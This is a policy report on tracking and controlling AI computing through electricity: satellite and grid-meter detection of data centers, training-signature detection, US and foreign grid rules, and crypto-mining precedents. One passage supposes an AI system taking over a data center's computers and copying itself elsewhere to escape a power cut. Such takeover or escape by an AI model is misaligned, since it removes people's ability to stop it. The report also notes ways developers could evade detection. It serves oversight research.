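When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in other countries or in sites under 100 megawatts, which attract less attention. A government with more staff and its own satellites could presumably find more, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and those that opened in 2024 or later.

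Researchers can also use satellite images to study data centers where permit documents are hard to get. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page describes a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis. But without permit documents, researchers learn much less about what a company plans to build next.

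### How small a site satellites can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such equipment is unusual on a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1-megawatt data center can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or hotel, so it doesn't stand out.

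The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test. In it, an image-recognition program by the researcher Joshua Clymer identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. But the largest of those four had a capacity of only 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

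Epoch AI misses many sites well above 10 megawatts, probably because knowing where to look is much harder than recognizing a data center in an image. A country contains many industrial buildings, and someone has to check the likely ones.

A data center that satellites find may also have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, most of which would have been doing other work. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, and these run around the clock as AI data centers do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats satellite images as most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

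### Small sites on the grid

Small sites matter because developers can divide a training run among many places. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examines whether electric utilities could find as few as 16 H100 chips, the smallest group that any proposed treaty would require owners to register. He estimates their power use in three steps:

1. A server with eight H100 chips has a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip.
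2. Real jobs use about 80% of the maximum, so 16 chips and the rest of their servers draw about 16 kilowatts.
3. Cooling adds between 30% and 110%. At 60%, the total is about 26 kilowatts.

This is about as much as 20 average American homes use. Cooling takes a far larger share of the power than in a purpose-built data center, presumably because ordinary air conditioning is less efficient. A house using this much power would stand out on its own meter. To look for indoor cannabis farms, Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of homes that averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what this house would use.

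Businesses are harder to screen, because about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. But most use far more power by day than at night, while AI chips run steadily. The load factor, which is average use divided by peak use, is around 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a group of AI chips. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same proportion held for all 943,000 buildings, utilities would have about 7,000 to investigate. This estimate is rough because the sample consisted mostly of university and public buildings, and buildings nearer 25 kilowatts may behave differently. The data already exist for most businesses, because about 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters, which can record use every 15 minutes or every hour.

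A utility can also look for electricity that no customer's meter records. Power flows from high-voltage lines to substations, then along lines called feeders to local transformers and finally to customers. Engineers check for missing power with an energy balance: at each level, the power going in must equal the power coming out plus losses. If 400 kilowatts enter a transformer, the customers' meters add up to 362 and the equipment should lose 12, the other 26 kilowatts are going somewhere without a working meter. A utility with meters at several levels can narrow the search from a feeder to a street and then to a building.

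Parshall tried the calculation with data from the California Institute of Technology campus. The unexplained remainder normally varied by about 4 or 5 kilowatts, so a group of 16 chips switching on would stand out clearly. But about once a day the remainder jumped by 19 to 24 kilowatts for ordinary reasons, so a single jump of 26 kilowatts would be weak evidence that chips had switched on. Detection on a real feeder would be harder still, because the feeder may serve more than a thousand customers, with meters that report less often and clocks that aren't exactly synchronized.

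### British Columbia's cannabis farms

BC Hydro, the main electric utility in the Canadian province of British Columbia, has used an energy balance to find loads of about this size. By the early 2010s, indoor cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from it. Police records suggest that a typical farm had 20 to 32 kilowatts of lighting, so Parshall estimates that 3,000 to 4,800 farms were stealing power.

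BC Hydro installed smart meters and compared their readings with measurements from the grid. By December 2015 it had 9,116 measurement points, or about six for each feeder, and most of them used existing equipment. When the figures for part of a feeder didn't match, investigators went out to find the source. The utility says electricity theft fell by more than 80%.

The energy balance accounts for only part of the decline in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, but BC Hydro began to connect the grid measurements to its theft detection system only in October 2014. BC Hydro's 80% figure covers the whole smart meter program, which also included analysis of individual customers' meters. The case is good evidence that a utility can find thousands of loads about as large as 16 AI chips, but weaker evidence that any one technique works.

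BC Hydro also had a strong reason to look for electricity theft, which cost about $100 million a year. If a company pays for the metered electricity its chips use, an energy balance would show nothing missing. The utility would have no reason to investigate an unusually steady load unless a regulator told it to.

### How many inspections it would take

Chips that share a meter with a much larger business may not stand out in either kind of data. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide 16 chips this way. To find such chips, inspectors would have to visit some of these sites at random.

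He considers a training run of 10²⁶ operations completed within two years. It would take about 37 million hours of work by H100 chips, compared with the 246 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. With 16 chips at each site, the run would need about 131 sites, and inspectors would have to find only one to discover it. For a 95% chance of doing so within two years, the number of visits needed is:

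inspections a year = 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)) ÷ 2 ≈ 2,650

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a program of this size is practical for a government. However, its inspectors are already busy and would need training to recognize AI hardware.

The calculation assumes that inspectors know how many chips to expect at each site and always find them when they visit the right site. If they had to allow for every size of site from 16 to 2,048 chips, they would need about 6,700 visits a year. If they knew the size but missed the chips half the time, they would need about 5,300. Parshall also assumes that utility data would reveal the chips at any site where they use more than a fifth of the power. When he tested a very simple screen on real meter data, it missed 17% to 26% of such cases, which would roughly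 double the number of visits. Inspectors who relied on this screen and missed the chips half the time would need about 10,000 visits a year.

Smaller secret runs are harder to find by random inspection because they need fewer sites. Inspectors who didn't know the size of the sites would need about 40,000 visits a year to find a run of 10²⁵ operations, more than the safety agency makes, but about 800 to find one of 10²⁷ operations.

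Only a government with access to its own country's meters can do this kind of search. A foreign government would need the utilities' cooperation. Even at home, collecting meter data raises privacy questions, though American law protects businesses less strictly than households.

### Telling training from other work

Inspectors may be able to tell from a known data center's power use whether it is training a model or answering users' requests (inference). During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results before the next step. They use less power during the exchange, so the site's consumption rises and falls in a regular cycle, often about once a second. Users' requests start and finish at different times, so inference usually has no such cycle.

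In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to detect this cycle with a single meter on a whole facility's power supply. The cycle's timing varies because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a busy network connection can delay them all. A test for one fixed frequency therefore works poorly. In one simulation, it detected 98% of training runs when the cycle was steady but only 59% when it drifted slightly.

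The researchers' method follows the cycle as its speed changes. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then finds the path through these measurements that stays on the strongest frequencies without changing frequency too much between pieces. If the path is much stronger than the background, the method classifies the recording as training. Engineers use the same path-finding technique to track submarines by sonar.

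When no one tried to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs and wrongly classified 1% of recordings from sites doing inference as training. A site produces 288 five-minute recordings a day, so a 1% error rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a site doing only inference. To reduce false alarms, the researchers also combined the results from a whole day, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

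The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate falls to 33%. A utility's smart meter, which typically records use every 15 minutes, is far too slow. Inspectors would need to install their own meter and prevent the operator from tampering with it, so the operator or its government would have to let them in.

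All these results come from simulated data, because the researchers had no recordings from a real data center. They based their simulation of training on published descriptions of data center power use, but designed the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against measurements. The detection rate in a real facility could be quite different.

Some real recordings suggest that the method needs to search for a wider range of cycle lengths. Parshall used power data from three small jobs on 8 or 16 H100 chips, and their cycles lasted 10 to 16 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues search only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Large training runs may well have shorter cycles than these small jobs, and the method can look for longer cycles by analyzing longer pieces of the recording. But the once-a-second cycle is an assumption about typical large runs and won't fit every job.

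Other kinds of work can produce a regular cycle too. Servers that process a large batch of documents may repeat the same steps, and one AI chip that the researchers measured had a cycle caused by its own power controls. A positive result is therefore a reason to ask the operator for an explanation or to inspect the site. Developers can weaken all these forms of detection by concealing the work or spreading it over small sites, but this requires extra computing, equipment or staff.

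### What power measurements leave out

Power use doesn't show whose model is running. AI companies rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies, often under secret agreements. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry estimates the site's computing equipment at 237 megawatts and names Google as the owner of the chips, but lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user.

A site's power use is also a poor measure of how much computing it can do. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest AI data centers by power, with computing capacity expressed as the equivalent number of H100 chips.

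| Data center | Power of computing equipment (megawatts) | Capacity in H100 chips | H100 chips per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate, Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The Amazon site can use about a quarter more power than Abilene but has a fifth less computing capacity, mostly because its chips are different. An outsider must therefore know which chips a site contains to estimate its computing capacity from its power. Epoch AI often has to infer this from which chips the owner was buying when the site opened.

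The relationship between power and computing also changes as owners install newer chips. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site's power to rise by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028 while its computing capacity more than quadruples. A rule that applied only to data centers above a fixed number of megawatts would miss more and more of the computing it was meant to cover, unless regulators kept lowering the threshold.

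Even if outsiders knew the computing capacity precisely, they could not tell from that alone what a model can do, because its abilities also depend on its algorithms and data. They also could not tell from power use whether a model helps design weapons or translates novels.

Finally, a utility's meters record only the power that comes from the grid, and Parshall leaves other sources out of his analysis. This gap will grow if on-site generation spreads as SemiAnalysis expects. Satellites can still find large on-site generators, such as gas turbines and solar farms, and the air quality permits that turbines need can also reveal them. A small site with its own generator might show up in neither the satellite images nor the utility's records.

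## What can governments do through electricity supply, and what has it achieved?

Governments can refuse a data center a grid connection, attach conditions to it, cut the supply in an emergency, raise the price of electricity, ban construction or require reports on energy use. By late 2026, American authorities were using most of these powers on data centers, almost always to keep the grid stable or protect other customers' bills. None of the rules in force discussed here was made for AI safety. When governments used the same powers against cryptocurrency miners, many miners moved abroad or hid their operations, and worldwide mining recovered within months.

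### Who holds which power

FERC regulates the interstate transmission system and the rates for using it. States regulate retail service, decide which companies may supply a data center, and control where it can be built, as Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* explains. They usually leave zoning to cities and counties. Texas has more freedom than other states because its main grid is mostly separate from the rest of the country's, which leaves FERC little authority over it.

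| Instrument | Who holds the power in the US | Example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to connect | Utilities and line owners, under state and federal rules | Disclosures and fees under Texas's Senate Bill 6 | Law since 2025 |
| Conditions on a connection | State commissions and FERC | Texas rule on data centers beside existing power plants | Adopted April 2026, first major order in July |
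| Orders to reduce load | Grid operators and utilities; the US energy secretary has some emergency powers | Power cuts for large Texas users connected after 2025 | In force |
| Prices | State commissions for retail rates, FERC for transmission rates | Minimum payments for data centers in Ohio | In force since July 2025 |
| Construction bans | Cities, counties and state legislatures | One-year ban in St. Charles, Missouri | Adopted August 2025; opponents are challenging other bans in court |
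| Energy reporting | Federal and state energy agencies | Yearly reports from data centers in the EU | In force since 2024 |

### FERC's proceeding on large users

In October 2025, the US Department of Energy asked FERC to set rules for connecting users of 20 megawatts or more to the transmission system. FERC had historically not regulated such connections, and state regulators objected. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, FERC chose a narrower approach that claimed no new jurisdiction. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. It suggested defining a large user as a new business customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts.

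In FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which covers PJM, the commissioners ask whether PJM's rules are fair without certain provisions. They include:

- a deadline of 60 to 90 days for studying a request;
- a nonrefundable application fee, and disclosure of similar requests for the same customer;
- agreements that stop other customers from paying for grid upgrades if a data center never opens;
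- special service for users willing to cut their consumption when the grid is strained;
- hourly forecasts and live data on each large user's consumption;
- equipment, at the customer's expense, that lets PJM disconnect a large user remotely.

The last of these comes closest to an off switch for AI, but the commissioners want it for reliability, for example to prevent damage to transmission equipment in an emergency. When they mention AI policy, they cite the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan as a reason to connect data centers faster.

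The proceeding has not yet changed any rules. The grid operators had until August 17 to respond and could ask for up to 90 more days, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). Howland reports that major operators filed their proposals on November 16. RMI gives December 15 as the last day for others to comment. Utilities outside the six regions, including most in the Southeast, don't have to respond.

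FERC won't approve every way of limiting data centers. PJM, a regional grid operator, wanted to be able to cut power to large users that hadn't arranged for enough new generation to match their demand. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found in October that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory. A regional operator therefore can't decide on its own that data centers will lose power first. FERC could still claim more authority for itself. In June, Commissioner David LaCerte said of its transmission powers that "we will not hesitate to do so if our hand is forced".

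### Texas's Senate Bill 6

Texas already has several of the powers that FERC is considering. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, mainly to keep the grid reliable and screen out projects that developers don't intend to build. According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a developer must pay $100,000 toward the study of its request. It must also disclose whether it controls the site, whether it is considering a similar project elsewhere in Texas, and whether it has backup generators for at least half of its demand.

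Large users that connected after December 31, 2025 must also share in power cuts when the grid runs short, unless they provide a critical service. This is a real change because most grids spread such cuts across neighborhoods and spare large industrial users with their own high-voltage connections.

In Texas, data centers that want to share a connection with an existing power plant need separate approval. Under a rule the Secretary of State published in 2026, ERCOT, the state's grid operator, has 120 days to study the arrangement. The Public Utility Commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions.

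In one of the first major tests, the commission ruled on July 23, 2026, on a data center that the developer Crusoe wants to run beside a wind farm. Utility Dive reports that the site must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, without compensation and if necessary by physically opening a circuit breaker. White & Case adds that the wind farm must then make its power available to the grid, so the data center can't keep using it. The commission put the grid's needs ahead of concerns about the data center's hardware, and treated the risk as one the company had accepted in return for a faster connection.

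Companies have good reason to accept such terms, because a few hours without power cost them far less than opening a year late.

Texas can also use its power over connections to collect information. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the state's interconnection queue. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Sonal Patel, 2026) reports that he warned projects they could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community. A government could demand other facts about a data center in the same way, such as who will use its chips, though Abbott didn't ask about that.

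Texas also wants to attract data centers, which limits how strict its rules will be. When the Public Utility Commission adopted its general connection rules in September, it dropped a nonrefundable fee it had proposed in March and gave developers longer to start using power (DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

### Prices and the companies' pledge

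State commissions use special rates to make data centers pay for the power lines and plants that utilities build for them. Since July 2025, the utility AEP Ohio has charged new large data centers for at least 85% of the capacity they request, even if they use less. The commitment lasts up to 12 years. Requests from data centers then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the dropped projects were probably speculative, so the rule may have reduced requests without preventing much construction.

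Utility Dive reports that such rates are spreading to other states. They solve only part of the problem, because regional grid operators also plan long-distance lines that serve several states. Kansas regulators told FERC that their state's minimum payments don't protect existing customers if the data centers that justified a regional line are never built.

In March 2026, data center developers signed President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a commitment to shield households and other retail customers from higher electricity prices. FERC welcomed the pledge, but it is voluntary and concerns only bills. States still have to decide how to divide costs among customers, so any lasting protection depends on state rules.

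### Construction bans and the lawsuits against them

Cities and counties can stop data centers with zoning rules. St. Charles, a city near St. Louis, passed a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a large proposed site. Most local moratoria are temporary, and officials typically use the time to write rules on noise, water and power. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

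Public opinion favors more bans. A Heatmap headline in the newsletter Faster, Please! says 75% of Americans now oppose data center development in their area. Another headline reports lawsuits in 2026 that call data center moratoriums unconstitutional. The main Supreme Court precedent on temporary building bans, from 2002, gives governments some protection. The court ruled that a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, though it suggested judges should be especially skeptical of pauses longer than a year. A short ban while a town writes new rules is therefore much easier to defend than an indefinite one.

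Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt construction of AI data centers nationwide until the country has stronger safeguards on AI. Unlike the state and local measures, the bill uses limits on construction to seek safeguards on AI itself, including its safety and its effects on workers. It had not become law by December.

Another bill would make off-grid data centers harder to oversee. The DATA Act would exempt certain privately run electricity systems from federal reliability rules, according to McGuireWoods' *2026 Regulatory Outlook*. These systems would still need to be permitted under state law. If the bill passed, a company that disliked the conditions on a grid connection would have another reason to generate its own power.

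### Energy reporting

Since 2024, the EU has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and waste heat every year, with the aim of improving energy efficiency. A site with about 400 H100 chips would reach that threshold, so the rule would cover almost any data center that matters for advanced AI, except those used only for defense or civil protection. But owners don't have to report which chips they have or what they use them for, and the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole.

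The US government tried to collect similar data on cryptocurrency mining and failed. In January 2024, the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, began a mandatory emergency survey of miners. An industry group and the mining company Riot sued, and a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. The agency then dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was largely about the agency's use of an emergency procedure, so a survey that went through the normal process might survive a legal challenge.

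### Proposals to use electricity for AI safety

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI want to attach safety conditions to these existing powers. In the mildest version, anyone requesting a very large electricity connection would have to disclose who will use the chips, whether they will train or run the most advanced models, and how operators could shut the site down. Governments would then know more about these sites before a crisis.

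Under a stricter version, utilities could wait for a certificate from an AI safety or cybersecurity agency before they supply a large data center, just as they often wait for a building inspector's approval before they turn on the power in a new house. Grid engineers could then rely on the agency to judge whether an AI model is dangerous, which they can't do themselves. Companies that met the conditions might get their connections sooner, and others would have to wait or accept frequent interruptions.

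Other countries already set conditions like these for different reasons. Ireland requires new data centers to provide their own generation. Singapore makes developers compete for a limited amount of capacity, at least 200 megawatts in the current round, and offers more to those that use new kinds of green energy. Neither country considers the risks of the AI models that will run in the data centers, but either could add those risks to its criteria.

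After a site opens, the conditions could still require its owner to report new chips, major customers or generators. In an emergency, such as an AI system attacking other computers from a known site, a national security agency could order the utility to cut the site's power.

Supporters of this last idea argue that a circuit breaker can work when software controls fail. An AI system that had taken over a data center's computers would still need electricity, cooling, fuel deliveries and people to repair equipment. If it had to secure all of these before it could act freely, people would have more time to notice and respond. The argument is weaker for a system that can copy itself to computers elsewhere, because cutting the power at one site would come too late.

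The best-known draft treaty on halting advanced AI sets its limits on chips. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published it in 2025. According to Parshall, it would require owners to register groups of chips above a limit on computing performance (equivalent to 16 H100 chips) and memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work together over a network or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second. The definition doesn't include power use, so electricity records would only help find groups that owners failed to register.

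### Legal limits and the risk to other users

American utilities generally have a duty to serve. In return for a local monopoly, they must supply any customer who pays and meets the published terms, and they can't treat similar customers differently without a good reason. A utility that refused power to a company because it distrusted its AI models would probably lose in court. But existing rules allow a utility to act against a customer who breaks the terms of service. In 2018, a public utility in Chelan County, Washington, looked for people mining cryptocurrency at home by checking for sustained jumps in power use. According to Parshall, it disconnected or fined customers who used more power than their connections were rated for.

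A government can change a utility's duty if it does so explicitly. In December 2022, British Columbia told BC Hydro to stop connecting new cryptocurrency mines for 18 months. Conifex, a timber company that planned to build such mines, challenged the order in court as unfair discrimination and lost in 2024. The province has since moved to make the ban permanent and to ration power for AI data centers through a competition. American lawmakers could presumably write similar rules, though the split between federal and state authority would make a national rule harder.

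Suddenly cutting off large data centers can also endanger everyone else on the grid. On July 22, 2026, a routine disturbance on PJM's transmission system caused data centers using nearly 3.9 GW, almost 40% of the demand from all the large computing sites PJM serves, to switch to their own generators at once. PJM (2026) says it handled the event safely, but the sudden drop in demand affected voltage and frequency across the eastern half of the country and posed serious threats to the grid.

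PJM has proposed a rule that would require large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances. It has asked FERC to let the rule take effect on January 16, 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. Shutting down many sites at once in an AI safety emergency could also disrupt the grid, so operators would have to reduce their load in stages, as the 30-minute period in the Texas order allows.

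The July event also shows that cutting grid power may not stop an AI system, because a data center can keep running on its backup generators. During a winter storm in January 2026, the US energy secretary used emergency powers to let grid operators call on such generators to free grid power for other users. Backup fuel often lasts a day or two, or longer if trucks can deliver more. To stop the computing quickly, an authority would need control over the generators as well as the grid connection.

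A power cut also stops everything else at the site. A cloud data center may run hospital records and payment systems alongside AI models, and a meter can't separate their electricity use. Owners could divide their sites into circuits that authorities can switch off separately, but they would have to plan for this. The disclosure rules carry a different danger, because a government that knows who uses every large data center, and can cut off any of them, could use that power against political opponents or to favor particular companies.

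Texas comes closest to solving the practical problems. An order there requires full disconnection on short notice and specifies a physical breaker, but it applies only when the grid is in trouble. To use the same breaker against a dangerous AI model, a government would need new legal authority, someone competent to decide when to use it, and a way to deal with the backup generators.

### What happened to cryptocurrency mining

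Cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for controlling computing through electricity. China made the largest attempt to control mining this way. In May 2021, its central government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and over the following weeks several provinces ordered mines to close and power companies to stop supplying them. Officials cited financial risk and energy use. In September, the government banned new mining projects and said it would phase out existing ones.

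The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their income, to estimate where mining takes place. The table shows three countries' shares of Bitcoin's worldwide computing rate.

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% | 8% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35% | 18% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% | 13% |

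The worldwide rate fell by more than a third in June 2021, then returned to its earlier peak around the end of the year. Many Chinese owners shipped their machines abroad, and American companies installed new ones. Miners compete for a fixed supply of new coins, so each remaining machine earned more when the Chinese ones went offline. This gave miners in other countries an immediate reason to expand.

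China's share probably never fell to zero. Cambridge's researchers locate miners by their internet addresses, which miners can disguise by routing traffic through another country. The researchers suspected that some Chinese miners had done this over the summer and later stopped. They also reported that covert miners used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over small sites. By January 2022, China's share was almost half of what it had been before the ban. Hashrate Index, a mining data service, still put it at about 14% in October 2025.

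Some of the displaced machines went to Kazakhstan, where cheap coal power attracted more miners than the grid could support. The national grid operator began to ration their electricity in late 2021 and cut them off in January 2022. Officials estimated that unregistered miners used about twice as much power as registered ones. By March, officials had closed more than 100 illegal mines. Kazakhstan's share of Bitcoin mining was already falling, so the cuts drove miners away. Government action had moved the machines twice in a year, but Bitcoin's worldwide computing rate was higher than before the first move.

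New York passed a much narrower law in November 2022. Until it expired in November 2024, the state issued no new air permits to fossil-fuel power plants that supplied cryptocurrency mines directly. The law was meant to keep old plants from reopening to power mines, which would have made the state's climate targets harder to meet. Miners that bought power from the grid could continue, and the law probably had very little effect on the total amount of mining.

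Québec tried to limit cryptocurrency mining without banning it. In 2018, after cheap hydroelectricity attracted a flood of requests, the province restricted new supply for miners to a fixed amount and created a separate rate for those using at least 50 kilowatts. Its utility, Hydro-Québec, can make these customers cut their demand by about 95% at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. If it discovers within five years that a customer who requested power for another use is mining, it can charge that customer more for the connection. The province therefore regulates electricity according to what a computer does with it, as some AI safety proposals would. Since 2023, Québec's energy minister has also had to approve every new connection of 5 megawatts or more, whatever its use.

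These measures changed where people mined much more than how much they mined. Cambridge estimates that Bitcoin used about 89 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2021, the year of China's ban, and its 2025 industry report put annual use at 138 terawatt-hours. Individual governments could still achieve their own aims. Québec protected its hydroelectricity supply, and Kazakhstan relieved its grid. But a government that wants to reduce an activity worldwide needs other governments to act too.

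### Why AI data centers would respond differently

Price measures that drive out miners would hardly affect AI companies. A surcharge of 5 cents per kWh would cost the owner of an Antminer S21, the common machine described earlier, about $1,440 a year. That is more than the $950 a year the machine earned after electricity costs, so the owner would switch it off or move it. The same surcharge would cost Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site about $355 million a year, or 4% of its total cost, so a government would have to refuse an AI company power altogether to stop it.

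Large AI sites are also harder to hide than mines. A mining machine works alone and needs only a slow internet connection, so an owner can scatter machines among sheds and basements. Most AI training relies on fast links between thousands of chips in one place. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 20,000 H100 chips for two years. They would use 32 megawatts on average, and only around fifty American industrial sites draw enough power to conceal that much at a single location. Developers could avoid this by dividing the run among many small sites, but that would add cost and complexity. Inference is easier to disperse, because a small group of chips can answer requests by itself.

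Moving would cost AI companies far more than it cost miners, many of whom left behind little more than sheds and transformers. The owner of a one-gigawatt site could take its computing hardware, worth about $24 billion, but would have to abandon up to $14 billion of buildings and of power and cooling equipment. Each year without a new site would also cost about $10 billion in rent. AI companies with finished data centers would therefore probably accept strict conditions rather than move. Companies that haven't started building have much less to lose and can choose another country.

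Singapore's limits on ordinary data centers sent new projects abroad. The government effectively stopped approving new data centers in 2019, largely because of their electricity use, and began to accept a limited number again in 2022. Existing ones stayed, but developers of new ones turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, which went from having almost no data centers to being one of Asia's fastest-growing markets for them.

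## Can a country with plenty of electricity do without the best chips?

A country with plenty of electricity can use less efficient chips, but it still needs enough of them. China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, yet only about a tenth of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone there. This is mainly because China can't make or buy enough good chips. Control over electricity therefore gives a government authority over data centers on its own territory, but little influence over a rival that has plenty of electricity.

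### Trading electricity for chips

The amount of AI computing a country can run is the smaller of two quantities:

number of chips × performance per chip

available power × performance per watt

If chips are the limit, building more power plants doesn't add computing. But plentiful power makes inefficient chips usable. An owner can keep old chips running, or buy more of the weaker ones, and accept a bigger electricity bill.

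Better chips can also make up for a shortage of electricity. A company that can't get a larger grid connection can install chips that do more computing per watt. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as Blackwell, according to a September 2026 report on Huawei by Epoch AI. If that holds in practice, replacing the Blackwell chips in a one-gigawatt data center with Rubin would add as much computing as building another 4.4 GW of Blackwell data centers.

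### A Huawei system and an Nvidia system

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, sells a system called CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* explains that each chip has a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but Huawei makes up for this by using five times as many. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the system's speed as 300 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) and its power as 559 kilowatts. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack reaches 180 petaflops with 145 kilowatts. Three Huawei systems therefore match the speed of five Nvidia racks. The yearly figures below use the utilization, PUE and electricity price of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site.

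| | Three Huawei systems | Five Nvidia racks |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1,152 | 360 |
| Petaflops | 900 | 900 |
| Maximum power | 1,677 kW | 725 kW |
| Electricity per year | 11.9 million kWh | 5.1 million kWh |
| Yearly cost at 8.34 cents per kWh | $992,000 | $429,000 |

The Huawei systems cost about $563,000 a year more to power than the five Nvidia racks, or about a tenth of the racks' total yearly cost based on the Bank of Italy economists' figures. Industrial power prices differ between Chinese provinces, and each one-cent difference per kWh changes the extra cost by about $67,500 a year. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's systems use 2.5 times as much power per operation, rather than 2.3 times, which would raise the extra cost to about $640,000.

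The disadvantage is smaller for some kinds of work. When a model answers users' requests, its speed often depends more on how fast the chips read their memory than on how fast they calculate. For the same memory speed, Huawei's system needs only 1.8 times as much power.

Matching a one-gigawatt Nvidia site would take about 2.3 GW of Huawei systems. The additional electricity would cost about $0.8 billion a year, less than the additional buildings, electrical systems and cooling equipment, which would cost another $2.4 billion a year at American prices. The site would also need about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips, more than the 1.5 million AI chips of all types that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026.

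### What electricity can't replace

Huawei's production depends mostly on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year, half will use a slower kind of memory and only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM.

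Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, and they are much faster than Huawei's. Measured by computing capacity, Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. These forecasts depend on how quickly Chinese memory makers expand, but the gap is large enough that Nvidia would still be ahead even if the forecasts were far off.

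Using many weak chips instead of a few strong ones also puts more strain on the network. In a CloudMatrix system, all 384 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei's next system connects 8,192 chips but can't do this, so data traveling between distant chips may have to wait for shared links. Developers will be able to use more of the system's rated performance the better their software keeps related work on neighboring chips.

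Huawei's software is a weakness too. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, but could use Chinese ones at a higher cost.

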